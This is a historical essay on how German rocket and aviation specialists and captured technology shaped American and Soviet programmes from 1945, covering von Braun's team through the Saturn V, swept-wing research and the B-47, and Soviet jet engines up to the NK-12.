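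## The von Braun team in the United States, 1945–1969

Gröttrup's group lost touch with Soviet rocketry because it could not build or test its designs. Wernher von Braun's group in the United States eventually ran laboratories, test stands and a launch site, but the US Army gave it little to build in its first five years.

In the summer of 1945 von Braun told American negotiators that the smallest group he could move was 520 people. Colonel Holger Toftoy of Army Ordnance asked for 300 and got permission for 100. According to NASA's *Power to Explore* (2023), a history of the space center the team later founded, von Braun then helped cut the list to 127 while keeping it a cross-section of his organization. The researchers on it would therefore come with colleagues, and French officials believed that a researcher was of little use without them. In his interview with the National WWII Museum,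 Neufeld estimates that von Braun's group made up only about 20 percent of the Paperclip specialists, although it got all the publicity.

### The V-2 firings at White Sands

Von Braun and six others arrived in September 1945. The six went to Maryland to help organize and translate the Peenemünde archive, and von Braun went to Fort Bliss, an Army base outside El Paso, Texas. Most of the group had joined him by the spring of 1946. They lived in converted barracks behind a fence and needed an American escort to leave the base.

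The captured V-2 parts lay in the open desert at White Sands, a new test range in New Mexico. Soldiers had packed them hastily in Germany, and they had been transferred several times since. The staff could assemble only two missiles from matching parts out of 300 freight-car loads, according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020).

The Army had put the General Electric Company, not the Germans, in charge of the launches, under a missile contract called Hermes. The contract's first objective was to gain experience in handling and firing large missiles, according to the same museum's *The Hermes Program* (2020). The Germans interpreted their notes and drawings and taught the company's engineers to assemble, test and fire the V-2. They also directed the construction of a test stand that closely resembled one in Germany. Within six months General Electric's staff could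 do the work themselves, and most of the Germans went back to Fort Bliss.

General Electric needed only six months, while Soviet industry needed years for the R-1, but General Electric had an easier task. Working alongside some of the designers, its engineers learned to assemble and fire a finished design from captured parts rather than having to make their own.

The first missile took off on 16 April 1946, lost a fin and crashed after climbing 3.4 miles. The second, on 10 May, reached 70 miles. The museum counts 67 launches under General Electric's contract, which ended in June 1951. NASA counts 68, of which 45 succeeded. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Launch of a V-2 Rocket From America* (2021) gives more than 70, probably because it includes launches up to 1952. The success rate in NASA's count, about two in three, is not directly comparable with the five in eleven at Kapustin Yar,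 because the Soviet crews were trying to hit a target, while many of the American missiles only had to carry instruments to a great height.

Recovering those instruments was a new problem, because the Germans had not needed to recover V-2s during the war. American scientists first put their equipment in steel cylinders in the nose, but after each flight they found a crater and nothing usable. On 30 July 1946 the nose separated in flight, and the rest of the missile, no longer streamlined, tumbled and fell slowly enough to survive in recognizable form. The scientists concluded that instruments belonged in the tail, and in October they recovered a usable record of the Sun's ultraviolet light.

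### Small budgets at Fort Bliss

The team's main task in Texas was Hermes II, an experimental cruise missile to be launched from the top of a V-2. The team also advised the Army, the Navy and private contractors, and NASA calls the Germans of this period "advisers to the dreams of other men". In 1947 von Braun and two others proposed an engine with 200 tons of thrust, eight times as much as the V-2's, but the Army cancelled it, along with several other projects, for lack of money.

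At Fort Bliss the Germans became a closer group. They shared barracks, missed their families and faced suspicion from local people, and they began to think of themselves as a team. Neufeld told NASA's historians that he had found no equivalent term in use at Peenemünde. An American described the group as "a president and 124 vice presidents". Major James Hamill, the officer in charge, sometimes gave orders directly to von Braun's subordinates. Von Braun objected whenever he did so, and threatened several times to resign. Hamill ignored the threats but let him control the group. The Army was therefore keeping a complete rocket organization together when it had no large rocket for the Germans to develop.

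### How North American Aviation learned from the V-2 engine

In the same years, an aircraft company in California made more progress with the V-2 than the Germans in Texas did. North American Aviation, the most prolific aircraft builder of the war, decided to invest some of its profits in missiles. It hired William Bollay from the US Navy's aeronautics bureau to build a rocket team, and in March 1946 it won a contract for a missile later called Navaho. Bollay's engineers started from German plans for a winged V-2 but soon found that the designs were unstable. Navaho became a cruise missile that needed a rocket only to get it up to speed.

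The engine proved a better starting point. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society, the company worked through it in stages. Bollay's recruits came from the military and universities, so he brought in Samuel Hoffman, a former chief engineer of the aircraft engine maker Lycoming, for his practical experience. The team took apart two V-2 engines, examined them in detail, then reassembled and tested them. They called this the Mark I.

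For the Mark II, North American redesigned the German engine with American materials, fasteners, gaskets, manufacturing methods and engineering standards. It built three and pumped liquid through them but never fired them. Soviet engineers were doing the same kind of work for the R-1, but North American could stop early because nobody had ordered it to mass-produce a V-2.

It stopped in early 1947, when it got access to a rarer German engine, the Model 39a. The Model 39a had a single flat injector plate instead of the standard engine's eighteen injector cups. The plate was much simpler to make, but the Germans had never got it to work properly because the propellants did not burn smoothly, a problem called combustion instability.

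The company's Mark III also used a flat injector, in a cylindrical combustion chamber that was easier to make than the V-2's rounded one. The engineers kept the German method of cooling the chamber with fuel, but raised the chamber pressure and designed a simpler turbopump that delivered about 25 percent more propellant.

The new injector consisted of concentric rings drilled with small holes, with alternate rings supplying fuel and liquid oxygen. At first the engineers aimed the holes so that two streams of fuel struck each stream of oxygen. The burning became unstable as the engine built up to full thrust, much as it had for the Germans. After much trial and error, they angled the holes so that fuel streams struck each other in pairs, and oxygen streams did the same. The engine then burned steadily. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society, this was the first time the company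 had solved a problem that the Germans had failed to solve.

A few Germans helped, but they did not know how to make the injector work. Hoffman's team met von Braun and Konrad Dannenberg, who had both worked on the single-injector engine and could presumably say what had already failed. The company hired Dieter Huzel, a lead test engineer from Peenemünde, to design its test facilities. Other Peenemünde veterans came as consultants and suggested a device that shut the engine down when combustion became rough. It saved numerous thrust chambers, so the company, which was learning by trial and error, could make more attempts.

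Their help also did not prevent some basic mistakes. On 2 March 1950, the new thrust chamber exploded at its first firing, in front of invited guests. A designer had used mild steel for the dome that held the liquid oxygen, without realizing that the steel would turn brittle at minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers who had handled liquid oxygen since the early 1930s might have warned him, but only if they had seen the drawing or he had asked them.

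The complete engine first ran at full thrust on 15 November 1950. It produced 75,000 pounds of thrust, about a third more than the V-2's engine, and weighed nearly 1,000 pounds less. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Rocket Engine Evolution* calls it the first American engine more powerful than the V-2's. The work had taken almost four years from the arrival of the Model 39a, with a working German engine to study and German advisers available.

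In its next engines, North American replaced much of the remaining German design. It built the chamber wall from thin steel tubes, a method that Edward Neu of the American company Reaction Motors had applied to patent in 1950. It drove the pump with gas from burning a little of the propellant, which made the V-2's hydrogen peroxide system unnecessary. The Atlas, Thor, Jupiter and Saturn I rockets later used descendants of that pump.

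### Huntsville and the Redstone

By 1949 Toftoy wanted a new home for Army rocketry, partly because the commander of Fort Bliss had rejected his plans to expand. He chose Redstone Arsenal at Huntsville, a cotton town in Alabama. The Army was trying to sell a disused chemical weapons plant next to the arsenal. The Germans started moving there in the spring of 1950, along with about 800 other people.

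The Korean War began that June. The team received its first missile project of its own, the short-range Redstone, but the war also strained the Army's research budget, and the Army ended Hermes and cut Redstone's funding. When a contractor bid $75,000 to build a test stand, Karl Heimburg, who ran the test laboratory, had his own people build one from $1,000 worth of materials. James Kingsbury, a later manager at Huntsville, pointed out that the comparison was unfair because only the bid included wages.

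The Army wanted the team to use existing components where possible. According to NASA, von Braun wrote that "we decided to adapt to our purpose" the engine North American had built for Navaho. The leading designers of the V-2 thus took their engine from an American company that had learned from the V-2 engine and improved on it.

No company bid to manufacture the Redstone, so the Defense Department had to persuade the carmaker Chrysler to take the job. The Huntsville laboratories designed and built the first 17 missiles, trained Chrysler's staff and then handed over the work, according to NASA's *The Center in the Saturn Years*. The team first launched a Redstone in August 1953 and fired 36 more test missiles before declaring it operational in 1958. American Spacecraft's *Concepts and Origins*, from a history of the Saturn rockets, attributes this long test program to the cautious, step-by-step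 engineering the group had developed at Peenemünde.

### Explorer 1

In 1953 von Braun proposed launching a satellite with existing hardware. Two years later a Defense Department panel chose a Navy project, Vanguard, instead. Vanguard's supporters argued that its rocket came from a research program and would not interfere with work on missiles. According to NASA, some people suspected that officials did not want a German team to launch the first American satellite.

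In September 1956 von Braun's organization, now the Army Ballistic Missile Agency, launched a Jupiter-C, a modified Redstone with solid-fuel upper stages. The top stage was a dummy, and the Defense Department sent observers to make sure the Army did not use a live one and put it into orbit. Von Braun later said that a live stage and a different trajectory would have been enough to launch a satellite. He had an interest in saying so, but the observers' presence suggests that officials also thought it was possible, a year before Sputnik.

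The Defense Department gave the Army permission to launch a satellite on 8 November 1957, after the second Sputnik. Vanguard exploded on its launch pad on 6 December, and the Army launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, 84 days after getting permission. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California built the satellite and the upper stages, James Van Allen of the University of Iowa supplied the instruments, and North American built the first-stage engine. The Army agency contributed a tested launcher and the ability to prepare it quickly.

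By the time the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, it had sent nearly all of its German rocket specialists home, and the American government had told von Braun's team to wait. This makes it hard to accept the claim by some American critics that the Soviet Union succeeded because it had taken the better Germans.

### Posts and numbers

By the late 1950s the Germans held most of the leading technical posts in Huntsville. Ullo (2016), in *Twelve Scientific Specialists of the Peenemuende Team*, lists them as they were shortly before the team moved to NASA, the civilian space agency:

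| Field | Head |
|---|---|
| Development operations as a whole | Wernher von Braun (deputy: Eberhard Rees) |
| Aeroballistics | Ernst Geissler |
| Computation | Helmut Hoelzer |
| Fabrication and assembly | Hans Maus |
| Guidance and control | Walter Haeussermann |
| Missile firing | Kurt Debus |
| Research projects | Ernst Stuhlinger |
| Structures and mechanics | William Mrazek |
| Support equipment | Hans Hueter |
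| Systems analysis and reliability | Erich Neubert |
| Testing | Karl Heimburg |

In July 1960 this organization became NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, with von Braun as director. Two years later, Debus's launch group in Florida became a separate center, now the Kennedy Space Center. Arthur Rudolph, who had asked for concentration camp prisoners to build the V-2, managed the Saturn V program. The US Justice Department reopened his case in the 1980s.

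Only 100 of the 4,670 people who moved to NASA were Germans, or about 2 percent. Marshall's own staff grew to 7,740 by the summer of 1966, and with contractors its workforce peaked at over 22,000. The Germans were concentrated in senior positions, so their share of the staff understates their influence, but it also shows how much of the work other people did.

Many of those people had learned on the job under the Germans. During the Korean War the Army drafted young engineers and sent some of them to Huntsville. In 1951 it pulled Kingsbury, an electrical engineer, out of a unit bound for Korea. His first task was to turn a chemical weapons warehouse into a laboratory. He stayed for 36 years and eventually headed science and engineering at Marshall. Soviet engineers worked closely with Gröttrup's colleagues for little more than a year, while the Americans at Huntsville had a decade or two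 to learn what the Germans could not write down.

### Habits of the group

The team believed in the arsenal system, in which government employees design, build and test the first versions of a weapon before a company manufactures it. They had worked this way at Peenemünde, where Dornberger wanted "everything under one roof". The US Army had used the same system since the nineteenth century, so the Germans did not introduce it, but their training made them more committed to it. Heimburg said that German technical universities did not admit students without practical experience, while NASA writes that American engineers usually concentrated on design and hired others to build.

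At Huntsville each laboratory was responsible for any problem in its field, even if nobody had assigned it. Every week the laboratory chiefs and project managers each sent von Braun a page on their work and difficulties. He wrote comments in the margins and sent copies to all of them. When a Redstone rocket went out of control, a young engineer admitted that he had broken a rule by adjusting a control device at the last minute. Von Braun brought him a bottle of champagne, because the admission had saved the team from what might have been a long search for the cause.

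According to a story told at Marshall, NASA headquarters once asked von Braun how reliable a Saturn stage was. He asked five laboratory directors whether it would cause trouble, each answered "Nein", and he reported a reliability of 0.99999. The story may be embellished, but Marshall's engineers did distrust reliability statistics for rockets they would build only in small numbers, and relied instead on the judgement of people who had worked together for years.

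This knowledge belonged to the group, because it depended on who would notice a fault, whom they would tell and whether the others would believe them. Some of it could still be written down. In 1952 Debus proposed a written method for monitoring reliability, which separated parts whose failure would make the missile fail from parts that had a backup. All the laboratories soon adopted it.

The team also tested much more than other organizations did. William Lucas, an American materials specialist who later directed Marshall, said the aim was to test hardware "until we wear it out". According to NASA, testing accounted for half of the Saturn project's cost in labour and materials. Lucas thought NASA's later decision to test less was one of its costliest mistakes, although he had helped to establish the earlier practice.

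Von Braun's caution may also have kept the United States from making the first human spaceflight. In November 1960 an unmanned Redstone rocket, prepared for the Mercury human spaceflight program, rose a few inches, shut down and settled back on its pad. The prongs of an electrical plug were too short for the modified rocket, so the plug had come out too early. After a later flight in which the engine produced too much thrust, von Braun insisted on an extra test before anyone flew. It succeeded on 24 March 1961. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April, and Alan Shepard made the first American spaceflight, a short one that did not reach orbit, on 5 May. Without the extra test, however, NASA would have been trusting a man's life to a type of rocket that had malfunctioned on its most recent flight.

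### Friction with contractors

American companies disliked the team's methods. In 1958 the staff of NASA's first administrator warned him that the aircraft industry's association considered the arsenal system "hopelessly outmoded". They advised NASA to make clear that it was taking over the Army agency's people and facilities but not its "way of doing business". But for several years Marshall's laboratories went on working much as they had under the Army.

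Marshall gave its contractors very detailed requirements and then watched them closely, a practice its staff called "penetration". It stationed up to a tenth of its workforce at their plants. The Air Force had assigned 8 officials to supervise the contract for the Centaur rocket stage, and Marshall assigned 140 when it took over. One Marshall manager admitted that companies used to the Air Force found this "traumatic". They also disliked that Marshall knew what things cost, often because it had built a prototype itself. Heimburg recalled that when contractors asked for three times what a job should cost, Marshall told them it would do the work itself.

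When NASA's second administrator, James Webb, visited, the engineers justified this mistrust by showing him a rag they had found inside a rocket engine. At Cape Canaveral, construction unions objected to government engineers installing equipment and held brief strikes between August and November 1960 that lost 800 man-days of work.

The Apollo program, which President Kennedy launched in 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, was too large for the old system. Webb also wanted private companies to do more of the work. In 1963 von Braun gave new project offices the same rank as the laboratories, and in 1964 Marshall borrowed more than a dozen Air Force officers experienced in running large projects. An Air Force general took charge of the branch that supervised industry. The number of manual and craft workers on Marshall's payroll fell from 1,925 to 835 in about eight years.

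### The Saturn V

The Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, drew on work by many organizations. Its first stage had five engines, each with 1.5 million pounds of thrust, about 27 times the V-2's. North American's engine division, Rocketdyne, had begun work on that engine for the Air Force. The upper stages burned liquid hydrogen, which the Navy, the Air Force, a civilian government laboratory in Cleveland and several companies had studied since the 1940s. Marshall designed the guidance computers and built prototypes, and IBM manufactured the ones that flew.

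The team did not choose the route to the Moon either. Marshall had studied assembling or refuelling the spacecraft in Earth orbit, and many of its laboratory directors preferred this. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center in Virginia, argued for sending a small separate lander down from lunar orbit. Von Braun accepted that plan in June 1962, partly because the argument was delaying the design work. His decision surprised some of his staff.

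The team's main contribution was getting all these parts to work together. The rocket that launched Apollo 11 on 16 July 1969 was only the sixth Saturn V to fly. That was very few flights compared with the 37 test flights of the much simpler Redstone, but by then the team had years of American experience and a great deal of money. Robert Marshall, a propulsion engineer at the center, said that the schedule and the performance were fixed, so "we threw money at problems".

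### Corporal, Atlas and Polaris

Other American organizations developed rockets in the same years with much less German help, and their results are the best available check on what the von Braun team contributed.

The Corporal came from the California group that had built the WAC Corporal, which burned nitric acid and aniline rather than the V-2's propellants. The Army was already counting on the Corporal when it approved the Redstone, and it intended the Redstone as an addition to the Corporal. American engineers could evidently develop a guided missile for the Army without von Braun's team. But the Corporal was smaller than the V-2, so its development is weak evidence of how soon they would have built a large missile.

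The Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, is better evidence. Contractors built it for the Air Force, and it flew successfully within about a year of the Soviet R-7. In 1962 an Atlas put John Glenn into orbit, while the Mercury version of the Redstone could make only short flights into space. The Air Force could have started on the Atlas in earnest sooner, but it concentrated on cruise missiles until nuclear warheads became lighter. The delay came from warheads and policy more than from a shortage of rocket experts. However, the Atlas used engines descended from North American's work on the V-2. The United States could build an intercontinental missile without von Braun's team, but it might have taken longer without the captured V-2 engine.

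The Polaris, a missile for submarines, owed less to the V-2. In 1947 the Navy launched a V-2 from an aircraft carrier, and it broke up in flames above the ship. After that, the Navy was wary of liquid fuel at sea. In 1955 it joined the Army in developing the Jupiter, a larger successor to the Redstone, but it left at the end of 1956 to build the solid-fuel Polaris. The chemical company Thiokol had started work on the first large American solid-fuel motor in 1950 and flown it in 1953, according to *General Electric SSM-A-16 Hermes A-3B*. The Polaris still benefited from the Huntsville team's work, because its guidance system came from the Jupiter program.

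The team's experience may even have been a disadvantage with solid fuel. Maxime Faget, a spacecraft designer at NASA's center in Houston, later complained that Marshall's engineers were "liquid-fuel people" who looked for everything that could be wrong with solids. Dannenberg replied that a solid-fuel engine cannot be shut off in an emergency. That is a good reason for caution with people on board, but it matters less for a weapon.

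The closest comparison is between the Jupiter and the Air Force's Thor. They had similar ranges, closely related Rocketdyne engines and overlapping schedules, but von Braun's team developed the Jupiter largely in its own laboratories, while the Air Force relied on contractors. Both missiles worked. The team made a better choice about the heat of re-entry, covering the nose cone with material that melted and peeled away, while the Air Force preferred a cone that absorbed the heat. The Army's method became the standard, but an American researcher, Harvey Allen, was studying the same method independently in California.

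The United States therefore did not need von Braun's team to build long-range missiles. The team did save time at some points, most clearly with Explorer 1, when it had a tested launcher and the Navy did not. Its reputation for managing large systems rests mainly on the Saturn V, and the Air Force deserves some of the credit for how that project was managed. The wall charts Rudolph used to track thousands of parts came from military missile programs. Several of the managers Marshall borrowed in 1964 had learned to run large projects under the contracting system that Rudolph's colleagues distrusted.

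## Jet engines and swept wings, 1945–1956

The value of papers, machines and people is hard to separate in rocketry, because the United States and the Soviet Union took all three and used them together. The three are easier to compare in aviation. The swept wing reached American manufacturers mainly as theory and wind-tunnel data. The Soviet Union copied its first production jet engines from engines it had captured or bought, but it used whole teams of Germans to develop bombers and a new type of engine.

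### Why a swept wing delays drag

Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so it can reach the speed of sound there while the aircraft is still flying more slowly. An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound, and a wing's critical Mach number is the aircraft's Mach number when air first reaches the speed of sound somewhere on the wing. Just above the critical Mach number, shock waves form and drag rises steeply. For many years the only known remedy was a thinner wing, which produces less lift at low speed and has less room for fuel and structure.

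Sweeping the wing back gives a similar benefit without making it so thin. If a very long wing of constant shape slides along its own length, it does not push the air aside, so apart from friction the air flows over it as before. The pressures on the wing depend only on the part of its motion at right angles to the leading edge. When the wing is swept back by an angle Λ, that part is the flight speed multiplied by the cosine of Λ. The aircraft can therefore fly faster before the air over the wing reaches the speed of sound:

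critical Mach number (swept) = critical Mach number (straight) ÷ cos Λ

Suppose a straight wing has a critical Mach number of 0.75. Sweeping it by 35 degrees divides that number by the cosine of the angle, about 0.82, which raises it to about 0.92. At 40,000 feet, that is an increase from roughly 495 to 605 miles per hour. NASA's *Quest for Performance* explains that the real gain is smaller, partly because the air near the wing's root and tip does not follow this simple rule.

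Swept-back wings also have a drawback. Air drifts outwards along them, so the layer of slow air next to the surface thickens towards the tips. The tips then lose lift first, and the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that control roll, stop working properly. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Types of Wings and Transonic Flow* describes one remedy, thin plates on the wing that block the sideways flow.

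### Busemann's 1935 paper

In 1935, the German aerodynamicist Adolf Busemann showed at the Volta Congress, a meeting on high-speed flight in Rome, that sweeping a wing would reduce its drag at supersonic speeds. He considered only moderate sweep, where the airflow perpendicular to the leading edge is still faster than sound, so some of the shock-wave drag remained. During the war he extended the theory to sharper sweep, which brings that part of the airflow below the speed of sound and, in the ideal case, removes the shock-wave drag.

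The American delegation in Rome included the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and Eastman Jacobs of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government research agency that later became NASA. At a dinner after the meeting, the Italian aerodynamicist Luigi Crocco sketched an aircraft with swept wings and labelled it "the airplane of the future". According to Jones's *Adolf Busemann 1901-1986*, five of the dinner guests were present when American investigators interviewed Busemann in 1945. They all remembered the sketch but had forgotten about swept wings in the meantime.

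Jones thinks Busemann was ahead of his time, because even racing seaplanes then flew at less than 300 miles per hour. That figure is too low, since lecture slides from HAW Hamburg (2011), a German university, list a seaplane record of 440 miles per hour (709 kilometres per hour) in 1934. But even the record was less than 60 percent of the speed of sound at sea level, so Jones's explanation holds.

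Busemann's argument was public, and any aerodynamicist could have followed it without tacit knowledge. A German journal also printed it in October 1935. American designers ignored it for ten years because they had no aircraft fast enough to need it. German designers took it up sooner. In 1939 Albert Betz and Ludwig Bölkow tested swept-wing models in a wind tunnel for the aircraft maker Messerschmitt, which continued the tests throughout the war.

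### Jones's independent discovery

Robert Jones, an engineer at the NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, worked out the theory of swept wings for himself. He had dropped out of university after a year. While working as an elevator operator in a congressional office building, he studied mathematics at the Library of Congress. He also took evening classes with the aerodynamicist Max Munk for three years.

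In 1944 a company asked Jones how to calculate the lift of a glide bomb with a narrow triangular wing. He adapted a method that Munk had published in 1924 for airship hulls, but the result seemed so simple that he put it in a desk drawer. A few months later he found that such a wing did not show the usual effects of high speed, and he wondered whether its sharply swept leading edge was the reason. He then remembered another Munk paper, on swept wings at low speed, and realized that its reasoning should also apply near and above the speed of sound.

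Vincenti (2005), a former colleague of Jones, writes in the memoir *Robert Thomas Jones* that Jones's idea arose independently of German thinking. It was independent of German wartime research, but Munk had taken his doctorate under Ludwig Prandtl at Göttingen, and Busemann also belonged to Prandtl's school. Jones and Busemann had therefore learned from the same tradition, which Munk had brought to the United States about twenty years before Operation Paperclip.

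In early 1945 Langley's editorial committee accepted Jones's theory of slender wings but rejected his general finding about sweep. The committee's chairman, the laboratory's senior theoretician, did not believe that a wing in a supersonic airstream could behave as if the flow were subsonic. The NACA delayed publication until experiments supported the theory. Robert Gilruth, another NACA engineer, found that at the speed of sound a wing swept 45 degrees could have as little as a tenth of a straight wing's drag.

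In *Wing Plan Forms for High-Speed Flight*, a report dated June 1945, Jones calculated that at Mach 1.4 a sweep of 45 degrees is just enough to reduce the airflow perpendicular to the leading edge to the speed of sound. By then he had learned of Busemann's 1935 paper, which he cited, noting where its analysis ended. He also cited a German paper that mentioned effects of sweep at high subsonic speeds. The NACA had issued that paper as a technical memorandum in 1941, so the agency had held a written clue for several years without acting on it.

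### Schairer's letter and the B-47

In the spring of 1945 von Kármán led a group of American scientists and engineers to Germany. One of them was George Schairer, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist, then on loan to the Army Air Forces. Schairer already knew about Jones's proposal, and the group spent much of its 26-hour flight discussing whether Jones was right. At Busemann's institute in Braunschweig they found a large collection of unpublished wind-tunnel data on swept wings. When von Kármán asked about wing sweep, Busemann reminded his visitors of the paper he had presented in Rome.

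*George S. Schairer 1913-2004* (Warner, 2011) reports that Schairer wrote to his Boeing colleague Bob Withington describing the German results, and included a calculation for a wing with 29 degrees of sweep. Boeing was already designing a jet bomber that had to fly faster than 500 miles per hour at over 40,000 feet. Its first design had a thin, straight wing and was little more than a propeller bomber with jet engines. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Swept Wings and the B-47 Bomber*, Boeing owned the only private high-speed wind tunnel in the country, and its engineers began changing the model they were testing almost as soon as the letter arrived. They had only limited data, and settled on 35 degrees of sweep.

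Boeing still had to solve problems that the letter did not cover. In October 1945 the Army Air Forces rejected a version with engines mounted above the fuselage because of the fire risk. The engineers then hung the engines in pods below the wings, on thin forward-slanting struts, which avoided the extra drag of mounting them against the wing. The pods had no room for wheels, so the engineers put the landing gear under the fuselage, one set behind the other. The B-47 first flew in December 1947. Boeing's managers expected to sell far more of their conventional aircraft than B-47s, but manufacturers eventually built more than 2,000 B-47s.

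North American Aviation used German data for its F-86 fighter, which flew two months earlier. According to NASA, the company based the fighter's wing, also swept by 35 degrees, on studies for an unfinished Messerschmitt fighter. The Swedish company Saab quickly changed its Tunnan fighter from a straight wing to one swept by 25 degrees, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

The Centennial of Flight Commission says that nobody acted on Jones's idea until the German results confirmed it. That may be true of the manufacturers, but the NACA was already testing swept wings. The German data therefore probably saved the Americans months of work rather than years, and gave companies the confidence to commit to an unfamiliar design. Busemann moved to the United States in 1947, long after Boeing had chosen its wing. His 1945 interview may have clarified the data, but Boeing did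 not need him there to use them.

### Soviet copies of the Jumo 004 and BMW 003

A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it, and passes the hot gas through a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then leaves at high speed and pushes the aircraft forwards. The two turbojets that Germany mass-produced, the Junkers Jumo 004 and the BMW 003, wore out quickly. Germany was short of nickel, which helps steel withstand heat, so the designers developed a nearly nickel-free steel and air-cooled hollow turbine blades.

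The Soviet zone contained about 600 plants connected with aircraft manufacture, according to the Russian aviation historians Sobolev and Khazanov's *Military Trophies of the Soviet Union*. One was the Junkers works at Dessau. According to the Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-10A*, the occupation authorities at first kept the Jumo 004 in production there, but moved the work to the Soviet Union because making the engine in Germany broke the agreement to demilitarize the country. Vladimir Klimov's design bureau prepared the engine for Soviet production as the RD-10, and plants in Ufa, near the Urals, built about 1,300 between 1946 and 1948. Other factories copied the BMW 003 as the RD-20.

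In 1945 the Soviet government told two of its fighter design bureaus to build aircraft around the German engines. By early 1946 they had developed the Yak-15, with the Jumo, and the faster MiG-9, with two BMWs, according to The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force*. The main groups of German engine specialists reached the Soviet Union only that autumn, so Soviet designers did not need them to build fighters around these engines.

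German staff probably helped more with manufacturing. They had worked at Dessau under Soviet control, and Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian engine designer from Junkers, spent time at Ufa while the RD-10 was in production there. But the main task of the groups deported in October 1946 was to get more thrust from the Jumo 004 and BMW 003 and continue work on larger engines, rather than to copy existing ones, according to Military Review's *How specialists from Junkers, Heinkel, BMW promoted the Soviet jet aircraft industry*.

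The copies also had the original engines' weaknesses. The first RD-10s were officially rated for 25 hours between overhauls but ran for 17 at most. Later versions lasted longer and produced more thrust because Soviet factories had raw materials that Junkers had lacked. Soviet engineers could learn from the captured engines how Junkers had coped with a shortage of nickel, but not how it would have designed the engine with plenty of it.

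### The Rolls-Royce Nene

Soviet designers wanted a more powerful engine for their next fighters. Their own first turbojet, Arkhip Lyulka's TR-1, was unsuccessful, according to the aviation site page *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*. The British company Rolls-Royce was selling the Nene, which produced 5,000 pounds of thrust, about two and a half times as much as the RD-10. The Nene compressed air with a spinning wheel that flung it outwards, which made the engine wider but simpler and sturdier than the German engines, which passed air through many rows of small blades.

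On 17 June 1946 the Soviet Council of Ministers approved the purchase of the Nene and the smaller Derwent engines. Clement Attlee's Labour government wanted better relations with Moscow and let Rolls-Royce export 40 Nenes, according to *Klimov VK-1 / RD-45 / Shenyang PF-1* (2025). That December Klimov went to England for nearly three weeks with the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan and the metallurgist Kishkin. Sending a metallurgist suggests that Moscow expected the engine's alloys to be hard to copy.

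Klimov's bureau copied the Nene without a licence as the RD-45. Air & Space Magazine's *The Comet Affair* reports that Soviet technicians had built copies and installed them in the first MiG-15s within 18 months of the first shipment. By 1950 Soviet factories were making more than 200 of these fighters a month. Klimov developed the engine into the more powerful VK-1, used in later MiG-15s. His engineers therefore understood the Nene well enough to improve it, as Glushko had done with the V-2's engine.

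The Nene is the best evidence that a country can copy a complex machine without employing its designers, although the Soviet engineers had more than the engines to work from. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* says that Britain also supplied technical documentation, and Klimov had met the manufacturer. The museum adds that the Soviet Union was by then producing engines with its own technologies, so the earlier work on the RD-10 and RD-20 may have helped. If it did, any German contribution to the RD-45 was indirect.

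### The German groups at Kuibyshev

On 3 November 1946 German engine specialists arrived at Experimental Plant No. 2, in a settlement on the Volga 30 kilometres from Kuibyshev (now Samara), according to *Junkers Jumo 022*. Other aviation specialists went to plants near Moscow. Sobolev and Khazanov, in *German Specialists in the USSR*, give the size of each group:

| Plant | German leader | Specialists | Workers among them | Work |
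|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 2, Kuibyshev | Scheibe | 350 | 172 | Junkers engines |
| No. 2, Kuibyshev | Prestel | 251 | 142 | BMW engines |
| No. 2, Kuibyshev | Lehrtes | 61 | 36 | Autopilots and other instruments |
| No. 1, Podberezye | Baade | 332 | 123 | Jet bombers |
| No. 1, Podberezye | Rössing | 187 | 64 | A rocket-powered research aircraft |
| No. 500, Tushino | Gerlach | 45 | 29 | An aircraft diesel engine |

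More than half of the 662 specialists at Kuibyshev were workers, a far higher share than among the deported rocket specialists. The engine groups could therefore make and test what they designed, and were under orders to do so, while Gröttrup's group mostly could only produce drawings. The Soviets also sent sample engines from Germany, including five Jumo 012s, Junkers's large new turbojet. They later sent about 3,000 machine tools and other items to the plants at Kuibyshev and Podberezye.

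The Germans at Kuibyshev also remained a close group. In May 1947 they elected a council to represent them, and when the security ministry ordered the management to dissolve the council, they carried on as the "Society for the Defence of German Interests". Mick found that German team leaders generally kept their authority unless managers split up their teams and moved the members into mainly Soviet ones. Managers did this only when they expected it to improve output.

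A government order of 11 March 1947 gave the two engine groups a new task, according to the website Aviation of World War II. The Junkers group was to design and build a 5,000-horsepower turboprop, the 022, and the BMW group a 6,800-horsepower one, the 028. In a turboprop, the turbine drives a propeller as well as the compressor. At moderate speeds it burns less fuel than a turbojet, so it suits long-range bombers. The groups could start from existing designs, because an official had proposed adding propellers to the Jumo 012 and a large BMW turbojet.

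Brandner came to Kuibyshev from Ufa and took over development of the 022. He had been an ardent National Socialist, but he worked willingly for the Soviet Union and later wrote that it had rewarded him for this. CIA's *German Engineers in the USSR* reports that the group was trying to cut the engine's fuel consumption to the level of Western turboprops, and that the 022 showed signs of drawing on BMW's 028. The Soviet Union had put specialists from two rival firms in one plant, where they could combine ideas that the firms would once have kept to themselves.

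### Kuznetsov and the NK-12

Nikolai Kuznetsov, who had been Klimov's deputy at Ufa, took charge of engine design at the plant in 1949. Wikipedia's *Kuznetsov TV-2* traces the German engine, by then called the TV-022, through the TV-2, which first ran in 1951, to the NK-12. The last step was the largest because the Tu-95, a new intercontinental bomber, needed engines of about 12,000 horsepower, more than twice the power of the original 022.

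The plant first coupled two TV-2s to a single gearbox. The first Tu-95 flew with these paired engines in November 1952, but it crashed in May 1953 after a gearbox failed and an engine caught fire. The plant replaced each pair with a single large engine, the TV-12, for the second prototype, which flew in February 1955. The TV-12 went into service as the NK-12, named after Kuznetsov's initials, and later versions produced about 15,000 horsepower.

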